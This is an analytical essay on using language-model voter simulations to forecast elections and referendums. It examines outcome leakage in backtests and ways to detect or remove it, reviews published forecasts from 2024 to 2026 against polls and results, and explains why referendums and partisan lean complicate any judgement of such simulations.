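Their formula shows why even a vague trace of the outcome matters. Let H be the forecast the model would have made honestly, Y the outcome (1 or 0), and w the strength of the leak, from 0 for none to 1 for full memorization. They assume that the leak pulls the forecast P towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w)H + wY.

This leaves an error of (1 − w) times the honest one, so the Brier score improves by

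(H − Y)² × w(2 − w).

Suppose a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome gives the eventual winner of an election a 50% chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. A half-strength leak (w = 0.5) moves the forecast to 75% and lowers the score to (0.75 − 1)², or 0.0625. That is an improvement of 0.1875, three quarters of the 0.25 that full memorization would give. With w at 0.3, the forecast moves only to 65% but still gets 51% of the full improvement.

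Leaked knowledge of the outcome improves a forecast's score most when the outcome would otherwise have been a surprise. If a forecast made without the leak gave the winner 90%, the leak can improve its Brier score by at most 0.01, but if it gave the winner 10%, the leak can improve it by up to 0.81. Unexpected swings in opinion are surprises of this kind, so backtests are least reliable for the events that sellers of simulations most want to claim they can detect.

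To test the formula, the researchers continued training two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, mixed with AI-written articles about forecasting questions. Only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. A single article about a question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 copies of the article by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063, though a national election generates far more than 64 articles. At 64 copies, the gain was 13 times as large for the hardest fifth of the questions as for the easiest fifth. The formula overstated the gain on the hardest questions, because the model absorbed less of the leak there.

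### Two ways to measure a leak

Measuring a leak requires information from outside the backtest, such as a reliable cutoff date. Background information should become outdated gradually, while access to outcomes ends abruptly, so a sudden worsening of the score at the cutoff suggests a leak. The size of that jump is a less reliable measure of the leak. In the experiment with the two copies, the one that had received the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the clean one, but the true inflation was only 0.024 per question. Most of the outcomes in the articles were "no", which enlarged the jump by making the model too inclined to answer "no" to later questions as well.

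The other source is a comparison model whose training ended before any of the test questions had an answer. Its score can change over the period because its information goes stale, but not because of a leak. Suppose the audited model's Brier score is 0.08 worse after its cutoff than before, and the comparison model's is 0.05 worse over the same two periods. The leak then accounts for the remaining 0.03, and adding 0.03 to the audited model's backtest score corrects for it.

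This comparison works only if the two models lose accuracy at the same rate. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leak in a Qwen model when they compared it with GPT-5, which they chose because it had a similar pattern of scores. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimated leak rose to 0.055.

The only clear sign of a leak among commercial models was a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, measured against forecasts that earlier GPT models had made before the outcomes were known. Measured against other companies' models, the jump was 0.034 and not significant. Five other models showed no significant leak, but these tests could have missed one smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

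Both methods are hard to apply to elections because they need outcomes from many different dates. The GPT-5.5 estimate used 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. Fourteen Senate races decided on the same night fall on the same side of any cutoff. Monthly polling averages would supply more dates, but neighbouring months are far from independent.

### Telling the model to forget

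The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that this worked for about 82.5% of direct questions about facts, but for only 19.2% of questions that a later event affected indirectly. For example, a model answering as of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because only information about the pandemic would justify an answer of 2021. Simulated voting involves many such indirect effects. A model could follow an instruction not to mention Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 race and still make its Democratic personas less enthusiastic about him.

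*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, with instructions to use only information from before 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on questions settled before and after their knowledge cutoffs. It closed 48% of the gap between the two groups overall and 91% for business questions, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder for models to suppress.

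Reading the models' explanations was no safeguard, because the advantage remained even though more than 98% of the explanations contained no later facts. Models trained to reason at length included the fewest later facts in their explanations but had the largest gaps.

Some of the remaining gap may come from fresher background information, as Zhang and Stadie's result implies. Li and colleagues point out that human forecasters found the two sets of questions about equally hard, which rules out difficulty as the explanation. They also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, with the later cutoff, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training had ended before the questions were settled, had 0.204. DeepSeek's background information was also more recent, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of fresher information from that of possible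 exposure to the outcomes.

Better instructions help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and recall a relevant dated fact before answering. On questions with indirect effects, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, which still left about a third of the answers wrong for the date. Asking it only to think step by step lowered the success rate to 25.1%.

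### Filtering claims by date

Another approach checks the model's reasons one by one. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduces TimeSPEC, a system that splits a model's explanation into single claims and finds when each first became public. It discards the claims that became public too late, searches for older evidence, and has a model make the final forecast from the claims that passed.

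The researchers measured the leaked share of the reasoning, weighting each claim by how much it changed the forecast. With a Qwen model and ordinary date-filtered search, the leaked share was 13.1%. TimeSPEC reduced it to 1.8%, while the Brier score worsened only from 0.146 to 0.161. They also used questions settled after every model's cutoff, so real leaks could come only from search. On those questions, TimeSPEC reduced the leaked share from 16.7–18.5% to 2.7–4.2%, depending on the model.

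This method is a promising way to clean up search results. It is less convincing as a remedy for memorized outcomes, because the model that makes the final forecast still has everything it learned in training. Li and colleagues found that a forecast can be contaminated even when its explanation is clean. The method also needs an explanation to check, and a persona's answer that gives only a 65% chance of voting for Trump contains no claims whose dates could be checked.

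### Models trained only on older text

A model trained only on text from before an election cannot have memorized the result, provided the dates on the text are right. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a model trained only on text up to 1999. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a series of models with yearly training cutoffs, so a researcher could simulate several past elections, each with a model trained only on text from before the vote. *Introducing talkie* presents a larger model trained on English text from before 1931, which could in principle simulate voters in the 1932 presidential election.

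Date-limited models are much weaker than the ones companies use, such as the GPT-6 that Verasight used for the Senate races. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports date-limited models with up to 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whose common sense and language comprehension approach those of Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, which are also small. If personas built on such a model failed, the cause might be the model's weakness. Success would still leave a seller's larger model untested. Even with older training text, a researcher could also adjust the prompts until they gave the known result.

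### A Czech election, five years later

In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the Czech parliamentary election of October 2021. They took 3,880 people from a representative survey and described each in Czech by ten traits, including age, education, district and interest in politics. Four OpenAI models then estimated each person's chance of voting and of choosing each party. The best simulations missed the official party shares by about 2.5 percentage points on average, similar to the errors of the last polls before the election.

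The models' training text, however, ended in October 2023 or June 2024, at least two years after the vote. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the result without any personas, its average error was 0.5 points. The model could already supply the answer, and simulating thousands of voters made it less accurate. The personas also came from after the election, since the survey behind them asked people how they had voted.

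The backtest is still useful for checking how the simulation works. It exposed a fault in GPT-4.1 nano, which gave 61% of the people a zero probability of voting. It also showed that the models associate traits with parties sensibly. In GPT-4o's simulation, support for PirSTAN had a correlation of 0.76 with support for SPOLU, the other opposition coalition, and −0.81 with support for ANO, the prime minister's party. These patterns matched how real voters had moved between the parties.

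But the backtest cannot show that the simulation would have forecast the result, or any change in opinion before it. About 370,000 voters moved from PirSTAN to SPOLU late in the campaign, according to a Czech panel study that Neruda and colleagues cite. A forecaster in September 2021 would have wanted to know about that shift, but the researchers simulated only the final vote, with models whose training text probably included analyses of the shift. They call their contribution "methodological rather than predictive" and acknowledge that their method cannot account for late events in a campaign. Sellers who advertise a backtest could run the same control by asking their model for the result directly and publishing its answer beside the simulation's.

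### A checklist for an advance forecast

An advance forecast, which the forecaster fixes and dates before anyone knows the outcome, avoids leaked results altogether. Zhang and Stadie prefer this approach whenever it is feasible to wait. It still needs protection against later adjustments and selective publication. Besides the target and the scoring rules, the forecaster should therefore fix and publish:

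- The model, frozen for the whole test. One with downloadable weights is safest, because nobody can change or withdraw a downloaded copy.
- The prompts, including any hidden instructions, along with the personas' weights, the turnout model and any corrections fitted to past results.
- The inputs, meaning saved copies of all the polls, articles and search results that the simulation used, with the time of collection. Other researchers can then rerun it without the polls to see what it adds.
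- The code and random settings. A company that wants to keep these secret can publish a hash, a short string computed from the files that would change if anyone altered them, and show the files to an auditor later.
- A public timestamp from an independent registry, because a company can edit a date on its own website.
- The number of planned runs and the rule for combining them. Afterwards the forecaster should release every run, including the failed and abandoned ones, for every race.

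## Election forecasts published before the vote

Companies and university researchers have made election forecasts that meet at least some of these conditions. The most convincing appeared in public before the vote, so nobody could alter them later. When a company announces its success afterwards, readers must trust its account of when it made the forecast and how many others it made. A simulation run after the election is weaker evidence still, even if the model's training text predates the election, because the researchers knew which result they hoped to see.

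Almost all of these forecasts give one estimate for one vote. They can show whether a simulation predicted the result better than the polls did, but rarely whether it detected a shift before them.

### The 2024 elections

In an early test, *United in Diversity?*, Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo anonymous background information about individual people and had it predict how each would vote in the June 2024 European Parliament elections. The weighted totals of these predictions were largely wrong. Accuracy varied between countries and languages, and better predictions required detailed information about each person's attitudes, which someone has to collect in a survey.

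*An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) published Aaru's presidential election forecast the day before the vote. Aaru had simulated at least a thousand voters in each key state and given them news up to midnight on Sunday. It gave Trump a 73.3% chance of winning Arizona, 62.1% in North Carolina and 61.8% in Georgia. It favoured Harris in Michigan (63.3%), Nevada (53.4%), Pennsylvania (52.4%) and Wisconsin (50.9%), and winning those states would have made her president. Trump won all seven states. Aaru also forecast three Senate races. It was right about Montana and Nebraska, with more than 92% confidence in each, and wrong about Ohio, where it gave the losing Democrat a 54.2% chance.

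Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) quotes Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink as replying, "A coin flip is a coin flip." This is a reasonable defence of a 51% or 52% forecast. Aaru's probabilities across the seven states have a Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% everywhere. But Fink also said that AI polling was still more accurate than traditional polling, and forecasts this close to 50% cannot support that claim. The results in the seven states were also correlated, so they provide little more evidence than a single trial.

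Aaru could also have its personas explain their choices. One persona, a divorced Republican woman in a Colorado suburb, switched from Trump to Harris in the final week over online privacy. The explanation is coherent, but a model can write an equally coherent one for a switch no real voter made.

Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Donald Trumps in the Virtual Polls*, picked the right winner. They had their results by October 30, 2024, and put a draft online before the vote. GPT-4o played 6,571 participants in the 2020 American National Election Studies, each described by traits such as age, religion, income and state. The researchers then blended the simulated vote in each state with the state's past results:

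forecast share = *h* × past share + (1 − *h*) × simulated share.

They adjusted *h* until the formula matched the state winners of 2016 and 2020 as closely as possible, then applied it to 2024. It predicted 309 electoral votes for Trump, who won 312. The total makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because two errors partly cancelled out. The forecast wrongly had Trump losing Nevada, which has six electoral votes, and winning New Hampshire, which has four.

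Getting two states wrong is still impressive, but someone who had copied the 2016 state winners would have missed only Nevada. Nobody could know beforehand that 2016 would be a better guide than 2020, when Joe Biden won six of the seven swing states, but the formula relied partly on the 2016 results. Without the past results, the simulation got six states wrong but still predicted that Trump would win, so it deserves some credit too.

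In a version of the same paper dated February 12, 2025, Jiang and colleagues forecast the German election held eleven days later. They corrected the simulated vote shares using the 2017 and 2021 election results.

| Party | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (conservative) | 33.1% | 28.5% |
| AfD (far right) | 23.9% | 20.8% |
| SPD (social democratic) | 19.6% | 16.4% |
| Greens | 15.2% | 11.6% |
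| The Left | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| FDP (liberal) | 3.8% | 4.3% |

The forecast shares add up to 100% without the BSW, a party founded in 2024 that won almost 5%. This partly explains why the forecast was too high for the larger parties. The error on The Left matters more for early detection. The party surged in the last weeks of the campaign, and polls in mid-February already showed it at about 6%, but the simulation put it close to the 4.9% it had won in 2021.

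### Reading real people's posts

*The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, by Cerina and Duch, describes PoSSUM, a system that produced estimates every two weeks during the 2024 American campaign. Its language model reads what real people write on the social network X, so the objection that simulations collect no new data does not apply to it.

The system first searches for accounts that mentioned the candidates during the past week. People who post about politics are unusual, so it also collects accounts that discussed other trending topics, such as football or a new iPhone. The language model discards organisations, bots and people outside the United States. It matches each remaining user to a type of voter defined by sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote, and drops users whose type already has enough members. Then it reads each user's latest posts, infers their vote, and scores how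 speculative the inference is. A statistical model estimates support within each type, and these estimates are weighted using census figures.

After the Democratic convention in August, PoSSUM had Trump ahead by 47% to 46%. After the September debate, it had Harris ahead by 48% to 47%. Cerina and Duch argue for the method on the grounds that both estimates closely tracked other polls, which suggests that posts contain usable information about votes. But estimates that match polls from the same weeks don't detect shifts earlier than those polls, and a two-point change in the margin is smaller than the sampling error of most polls. Both estimates describe opinion about two months or more before the vote, so Trump's eventual 1.5-point win neither confirms nor refutes them.

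The method's main weakness is that it leaves out people who don't post. A young woman on X may differ politically from an otherwise similar woman who isn't on it, and weighting by age and sex cannot correct that. Cerina and Duch acknowledge this and would like to add Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but those companies restrict access to their data. A later paper, *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2025), applies the method to posts from before the 2020 election and finds that the model's classifications of users tend to match those of human raters. This supports using the model to infer users' characteristics from their posts, but the study was not a forecast made before the vote, because the researchers already knew who had won.

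### Four models, one by-election

In June 2026, voters in Makerfield, a constituency in Greater Manchester, chose a new member of parliament. Labour's candidate was Andy Burnham, the region's mayor. His main opponent was Robert Kenyon of Reform UK, a right-wing party that was doing well in national polls and had made big gains in May's English local elections. Reskilled's *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs* (2026) appeared after the polls closed but before the result, so its forecasts could not have been adjusted to match the count.

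Four models each simulated 42,265 voters, the expected turnout. Each persona had an age, a gender, an ethnicity and a rough level of household deprivation, in proportions that matched the constituency. Each also received a page of background on the election, including national polls and recent local results, and a list of the 14 candidates in random order.

Burnham won by about 9,000 votes. The simulation using GPT-5.4-mini predicted his win and came close to that margin. The simulations using DeepSeek V4-flash, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1-flash-lite all predicted a win for Kenyon, and those using Grok and Gemini put Burnham third, behind the Green candidate. On the afternoon of the vote, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put Burnham's chances at 94%.

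A company that ran only the GPT version could have advertised a remarkable success. All four runs used the same personas and page of background, so the choice of model alone changed the predicted winner. Reskilled draws much the same conclusion and says the experiment reveals more about the models than about forecasting. The models were small and cheap, and stronger ones might agree more often.

All four predicted almost no support for Restore Britain, a party founded in February 2026, which came third. New and fast-growing parties are a recurring problem for these simulations, as the German forecast also showed. In *Forecasting the 2026 Victoria State Election with Silicon Sampling*, Alexander studies an Australian election made especially uncertain by the popularity of One Nation, a right-wing party. His personas receive news articles and fill in complete ballots, ranking the candidates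 for each of the state's 88 lower-house seats. Alexander considers the forecast less important than finding out which choices of method change it, and therefore what forecasters should disclose.

### Successes reported afterwards

*A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that nearly two million people voted in New York City's mayoral primary, and that Aaru simulated all of them and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. The article doesn't specify whether the 2,000 votes refer to the winner's total, the lead or the turnout. It is also unclear which election the claim refers to, because about 1.1 million people voted in the Democratic primary and about two million voted in that November's general election. The claim may be true, but checking it would require a forecast dated before the vote, and the article, published a year after the June 2025 primary,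 doesn't include one.

Aaru prefers to convince clients privately. A prospective client brings an old survey, and Aaru simulates it without seeing the answers. Its co-founder Ned Koh gave Roytburg an example from EY, a consultancy and Aaru partner. In EY's survey, 82% of people said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after inheriting. Koh put the share who actually do so at 20% to 30%, and the simulation gave about 40%. But outsiders cannot see how many such trials failed, and Aaru has a strong reason to mention the successes.

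Synthetic Users, another seller of simulations, reports that it published predictions for every Senate and governor's race the day before the 2026 midterms and got 60 of 70 right. Most such races are never close. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the Cook Political Report, which rates how competitive elections are, listed only six Senate races as toss-ups in its final ratings. The 60 correct predictions would be more informative if compared with the number someone would have gotten right by following those ratings.

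The company reports that five days before Brazil's presidential runoff, its simulation of 600 Brazilians showed Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ahead of Flávio Bolsonaro by 4.3 points, while pollsters had Bolsonaro winning. Lula won by 3.5 points. If the company's dated post is reliable, the simulation correctly predicted the winner when the polls did not, though this could have been luck or the result of a political lean in the model.

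A forecast published before the vote can still be hard to score. Synthetic Users' *What 10,000 Synthetic Voters Said About the Colorado Governor Primary* (2026) gives Michael Bennet 53.4% against Phil Weiser, with a 90% interval of 49.1% to 57.8%. The company sensibly promises to grade the winner, the margin and whether the result fell within the interval. But it commits only to publishing before officials certify the result, which happens after the count. It also introduced the simulation as a live test, yet the paper ends by stating that it is "not a forecast of the actual outcome".

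Civly's post on the New York congressional primaries came out the day before the vote. In it, dbarkhuff named Micah Lasher the frontrunner in the 12th District, gave Cait Conley "a slight advantage" in the 17th, and called the 7th a toss-up between Claire Valdez and Antonio Reynoso. The post didn't give percentages for each candidate, so readers can't calculate how large Civly's errors were, and a win by either Valdez or Reynoso would have fit the forecast for the 7th.

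Researchers have also simulated past elections using models trained before the results were known. *FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a Qwen model from April 2024 to simulate 1,000 voters in each of that year's seven swing states. In the simulation, Trump won six of the states and lost Nevada by 0.17 points. He actually won Nevada by about three points, though the researchers call the simulated result almost exactly right.

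The researchers' own tests show how much the forecast depended on choices they could make after seeing the simulation's output. When the personas included only demographic traits, Harris led in Pennsylvania by almost 12 points. Adding religion reduced her lead to about eight, and the researchers justified the addition partly because it brought the figures closer to a September poll. Trump won the state in the main simulation, which also included summaries of both candidates' policies and used a setting that made the model's responses more random. These choices are defensible, but if the simulation had still favoured Harris, the researchers would have had reason to keep looking for improvements.

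### Fourteen Senate races

The most informative American test so far came in November 2026. Verasight simulated 14 competitive Senate races and froze its forecasts five weeks before election day. It drew its personas from a population table that matched the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6 then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The accompanying table compares the simulation with polling averages from the day of the freeze.

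| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE on the margin, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans, in points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners named correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The comparison is fair in the most important respect, since the simulation and the polls were equally old. But the report came out on November 18, so readers have to trust Verasight about the date of the freeze. Verasight sells surveys, so it has no reason to make a simulation look good by backdating it. A more serious worry is that it had little incentive to build the best possible simulation, although it used one of the strongest models available and a method it had documented publicly.

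Verasight scored the forecasts against returns as of November 5, while some states were still counting. Stevenson (2026) reports in *How polls, forecasts got Mississippi Senate race so wrong* that Mississippi had no declared winner until November 11, and that the Democrat Scott Colom won, contrary to the forecasts. The final figures may therefore differ slightly.

A single RMSE mixes two kinds of error. One is a lean that affects every state equally, and the other is the error in telling states apart. They combine as

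RMSE² = (average error)² + (spread of the errors)².

The spread is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or 5.1 points, for the polls. The simulation's stronger Republican lean therefore accounts for about two-thirds of its disadvantage in squared error. The remaining gap is modest, and 14 races are too few to establish it firmly.

Verasight also compared its simulated voter groups with the CNN Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted. Simulated and real differences between groups had a correlation of 0.79, so the model mostly predicted correctly which groups leaned which way. But it understated the differences, and it was least accurate for young people, independents who leaned towards neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024.

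Past behavior is least useful for predicting how those voters will vote next, and a forecaster looking for an early shift would want to watch them most closely. The errors probably also help explain the Republican lean. Verasight had calibrated its population to an election that Trump won, so the simulation would miss much of any later move away from his party unless the model predicted it.

Chatbots showed a similar bias towards the past when asked for forecasts directly, without simulating voters. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, the commentator Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots to forecast the election two weeks beforehand. With access to polls and betting markets, all ten predicted that the Democrats would win the Senate, which they did by 56 seats to 44. Without the polls, six predicted that the Republicans would keep it.

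The direction of Verasight's error is surprising given its first test. An extract in FlowingData shows that its best model in 2025 overstated disapproval of Trump, and the error on that question reached about 15 points for Black respondents. The models, the population table and the questions had all changed since then. A builder therefore cannot measure a simulation's lean once and assume it will stay the same.

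Verasight also simulated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey whose results were still unpublished when Verasight reported on the Senate races. Comparing the simulated answers with the survey's results will show how well the simulation does on questions that polls cover less thoroughly.

### A Democratic lead of 18.7 points

In the same midterms, a simulation of the House elections erred in the opposite direction. Jonaitis and colleagues, including Cerina and Duch, who had built PoSSUM, based their method on psychological research into how people answer survey questions. Their voters, unlike PoSSUM's, were imaginary personas, each with a biography and memories of major events. Each persona went through several steps before deciding whether to vote and for whom. The researchers randomly assigned some personas to form a judgement from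 current news and others to rely on memory alone.

The simulation ran for one week, and a statistical model produced estimates for the country and each district. Personas that read the news gave the Democrats a larger lead than those that relied on memory, although the difference was very uncertain. Overall, the simulation put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

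The simulation forecast a Democratic margin ten points larger than the polls did, which looked like a failure at that stage, but the Democrats then did much better than the polls had suggested. Ten days after the election, Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, estimated that they were on course to win the national House vote by about 14 points. By that estimate, the simulation was 4.7 points too high and the polling average 5.3 points too low.

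The ranking is fragile, because 13.7 points is exactly halfway between the two forecasts. If the final lead turns out to be 14, the simulation was closer, and if it is 13, the polls were. Morris's own last poll, which had the Democrats ahead by 12, was closer than either. (Morris also works with Verasight and is an author of its Senate test.)

Jonaitis and colleagues describe a persistent leftward bias as one of the method's main problems and conclude that the comparison does not establish how well the method predicts. The simulation also covered a single week, so it contains no shift in opinion to compare with later polls.

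### The record so far

The table lists the main forecasts, starting with those that have a public date. "Polls" refers to surveys from about the same time as the forecast.

| Vote and simulation | When fixed | Forecast | Result | Polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president 2024, Aaru | Published the day before | Harris, with four of seven swing states | Trump, with all seven | Nearly even |
| US president 2024, GPT-4o blended with past results | Draft online before the vote | Trump, 309 electoral votes | Trump, 312 | Nearly even |
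| Germany 2025, same method | Version dated 11 days before | The Left 4.5% | 8.8% | About 6% |
| Makerfield 2026, four models | Published before the count | Labour in one, Reform in three | Labour | Labour ahead |
| 14 Senate races 2026, GPT-6 | Frozen five weeks before, reported after | 9 winners, RMSE 8.3 | – | 10 winners, RMSE 6.4 |
| US House 2026, detailed personas | One week of the campaign | Democrats by 18.7 | Democrats by about 14 | Democrats by 8.7 |
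| Brazil 2026, Synthetic Users | Five days before, by the seller's account | Lula by 4.3 | Lula by 3.5 | Bolsonaro ahead, by the seller's account |
| New York primary 2025, Aaru | No dated forecast shown | "Within 2,000 votes" | – | – |
| Seven swing states 2024, FlockVote | Reported in 2025 | Trump in six | Trump in seven | Nearly even |

### When a lean looks like foresight

A rule that simply added ten points to the Democrats' lead in the polling average would have forecast a lead of 18.7 points for the 2026 House elections, the same as the simulation did. On Morris's estimate, the rule would also have been more accurate than the polls, even though it contains no information about voters that the polls lack. In 2020, when national polls overstated Biden's lead by about four points, the same rule would have missed by about 14 points.

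A simulation that had registered voters' anger with the president's party might also have forecast 18.7, so the result alone does not show whether the simulation detected that anger or just leans left. The other evidence available favours a lean. Yu and colleagues found that simple GPT-4o simulations were more than 20 points too Democratic in 2024, when the polls also overstated the Democrats. A simulation that leans left in most years will look prescient whenever the polls underestimate the left.

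The same caution applies to Brazil. Lula was the left-wing candidate, so a model that leaned left would have favoured him whatever voters thought. Correct forecasts of his victory and the Democrats' success are therefore weaker evidence than two correct forecasts would normally be. A simulation would be more convincing if it was further left than the polls when they underestimated the left, and further right when they underestimated the right.

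A fixed lean can easily change how a simulation ranks against polls. If Verasight had added the same bonus to its simulation's Democratic margin in all 14 states, any bonus between about 3.6 and 7.8 points would have given the simulation a lower RMSE than the polls. A 5.7-point bonus would have brought its RMSE to 6.0, against 6.4 for the polls, without adding any information specific to Ohio or Maine.

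This also limits what we can conclude from the simulation doing worse than the polls. On average, the simulation was 1.9 points more Republican than the polls, in a year when the polls were already too Republican. If the polls had instead been 3.8 points too Democratic, with everything else the same, the simulation's lean would have moved its estimates toward the result. Its RMSE would have been about 6.3, just below the polls' 6.4, and a seller could have claimed that language models had detected a Republican surge.

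Comparing districts within one election can help, because a constant lean shifts them all equally. Jonaitis and colleagues produced district estimates, so researchers could subtract the average difference between the simulation and a poll-based forecast, then check whether the remaining differences predict where that forecast went wrong. If they do, a constant lean can't be the whole explanation.

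It would not rule out a lean that varies between groups. Suppose the model always makes young people too Democratic, and in 2026 young people moved towards the Democrats by more than the polls showed. The simulation would then be most accurate in districts with many young voters, as if it had detected the swing. Only an election in which young people moved the other way, or did not move, would show whether the model had detected a swing or always leans the same way. If Morris is right that pollsters mostly misjudged who would turn out, a simulation that made its personas too Democratic could have reached nearly the right total because its errors in turnout and opinion offset each other.

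## Forecasting referendums and ballot measures

In a party election, a simulation can largely predict the result from the party each persona supports. This information is much less useful in a referendum, because voters accept or reject a proposal and the ballot has no party labels. American states call these votes ballot measures and often hold several on the same day as an election.

### Why these votes are harder to forecast

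Parties often give confusing signals in referendums. *Forecasting Referendums* (Quinlan, Lewis-Beck and Qvortrup, 2025) cites Ireland's 2009 vote on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, when the old rivals Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael both campaigned for Yes. In Britain's 2011 referendum on a new voting system, the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats campaigned against each other while governing together.

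Many voters also begin the campaign with no opinion on the proposal, and may not have heard of it. A language model answers as soon as it receives the question, so a simulation can show firm opinions that real voters haven't formed yet. Wording is another problem, because ballot questions are often long and technical, and Shor and colleagues found that small changes in wording can severely affect a model's answers.

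Campaigns then create opinions in ways that are hard to predict. *The role of vote advice application in direct-democratic opinion formation* describes a Swiss experiment in which some people used an online advice tool a week before a referendum. Fewer of them were still undecided afterwards than in the control group, and the tool changed some people's voting intentions. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californians a chatbot that answered questions about the state's 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital voter guide. The chatbot improved people's knowledge but had no clear effect on which way they voted. Someone who builds a simulation and gives every persona the official explanation of a proposal therefore can't know beforehand how it should change the personas' votes.

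People who remain unsure tend to vote to keep things as they are. Quinlan and colleagues quote the saying "If you don't know, vote no." Suppose a poll finds 48% for a proposal, 32% against and 20% undecided. Among decided voters, Yes leads by 60% to 40%. If three-quarters of the undecided eventually vote No, the lead shrinks to 53% to 47%. If one in ten of the original Yes supporters also switches, No wins with almost 52%, and a simulation that matched the original poll perfectly would have forecast the wrong result.

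Turnout varies widely too. Only 29.3% of eligible voters took part in Ireland's 1996 referendum on bail laws, which no major party opposed. In Switzerland, turnout reached 55.8% on March 8, 2026, well above the long-term average. *Mobilising support for the SRG initiative and individual taxation* (Schena, 2026) attributes this largely to how important voters considered two of the proposals. A turnout model based on past elections would miss such differences between proposals.

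### Late movement in Scotland and Ireland

Scotland voted on independence on September 18, 2014. YouGov's polls moved sharply in the last six weeks of the campaign. The table leaves out undecided voters.

| YouGov fieldwork, 2014 | Yes | No | Lead for No |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 4–7 | 39% | 61% | 22 |
| August 12–15 | 43% | 57% | 14 |
| August 28–September 1 | 47% | 53% | 6 |
| September 2–5 | 51% | 49% | −2 |
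| September 9–11 | 48% | 52% | 4 |
| Result, September 18 | 44.7% | 55.3% | 10.6 |

The lead for No fell by 16 points between the first and third polls, far more than the roughly nine points needed to show a clear change between two polls of 1,000 people. Someone who extended that trend in early September would have forecast independence. The later return to No is less certain, because sampling error could explain part of the Yes lead in early September. The gap between the last poll in the table and the result could also reflect late decisions, turnout or an error in the polls.

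Ireland had a larger surprise on March 8, 2024, when it voted on two constitutional amendments, one on the family and one on care. Polls a week earlier had suggested that both would pass, but 67.7% of voters rejected the first and 73.9% rejected the second. Pollsters had not recorded a swing of that size, so a simulation that followed the polls would have missed it too.

Polls are therefore a weaker benchmark for referendums than for party elections, and a simulation could beat them without being very good. Quinlan and colleagues compared polls with a formula based on economic and political conditions. For an ordinary Irish referendum, the formula is

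Yes share = 28.0 + 2.9G + 0.63M + 9.6B − 19.0R,

where G is quarterly economic growth six months earlier, in per cent, and M is the main governing party's share of the vote at the last general election. B is 1 if at least one party outside the government supports the proposal, and R is 1 if the proposal would significantly change the electoral rules. Otherwise, each is 0. With growth of 1%, a governing party on 30% and support from the opposition, the formula gives about 59% for Yes. A proposal to change the electoral rules would get only 40% under the same conditions.

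In 21 referendums with suitable polls, forecasts based on polling one or two months before the vote missed the Yes share by 13 to 14 points on average. The formula's average error was 11.1 points when the researchers predicted each referendum since 1992 using only earlier ones, though one prediction was off by more than 57 points. It predicted the winning side in 68% of those votes, but always predicting Yes would have been right 74% of the time between 1968 and 2024, when Irish voters approved 31 of 42 proposals. The researchers also built the formula after the results were known, and it includes adjustments for the 1970s and for the 1998 vote on the Good Friday peace agreement.

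### Trump voters who backed abortion rights

In the November 2024 election, Arizona and Nevada both chose Donald Trump for president and voted by wide margins to add a right to abortion to their constitutions. Many people must therefore have voted for both Trump and abortion rights.

Suppose a simulation gets the presidential vote exactly right but assumes that all Harris voters support their state's abortion measure and all Trump voters oppose it. In Arizona, Trump received 1,770,242 votes (State of Arizona, *Certificate of Ascertainment of Appointment of Presidential Electors*) and Harris received 1,582,860 (Akashic, *Arizona 2024 Presidential Election*). In Nevada, Trump received 751,205 votes and Harris received 705,197 (Akashic, *Nevada 2024 Presidential Election*). The results of the measures come from NBC News counts reproduced in *2024 Arizona Elections* and *2024 Nevada Elections*.

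| | Arizona | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's share of the two-party vote | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| Yes share if everyone followed their party | 47.2% | 48.4% |
| Actual Yes share | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Error in the Yes share, in points | 14.4 | 16.0 |

The party-line simulation predicts the wrong winner in both states and misses the margins by about 29 and 32 points. Even a perfect forecast of the presidential race would not have improved these predictions.

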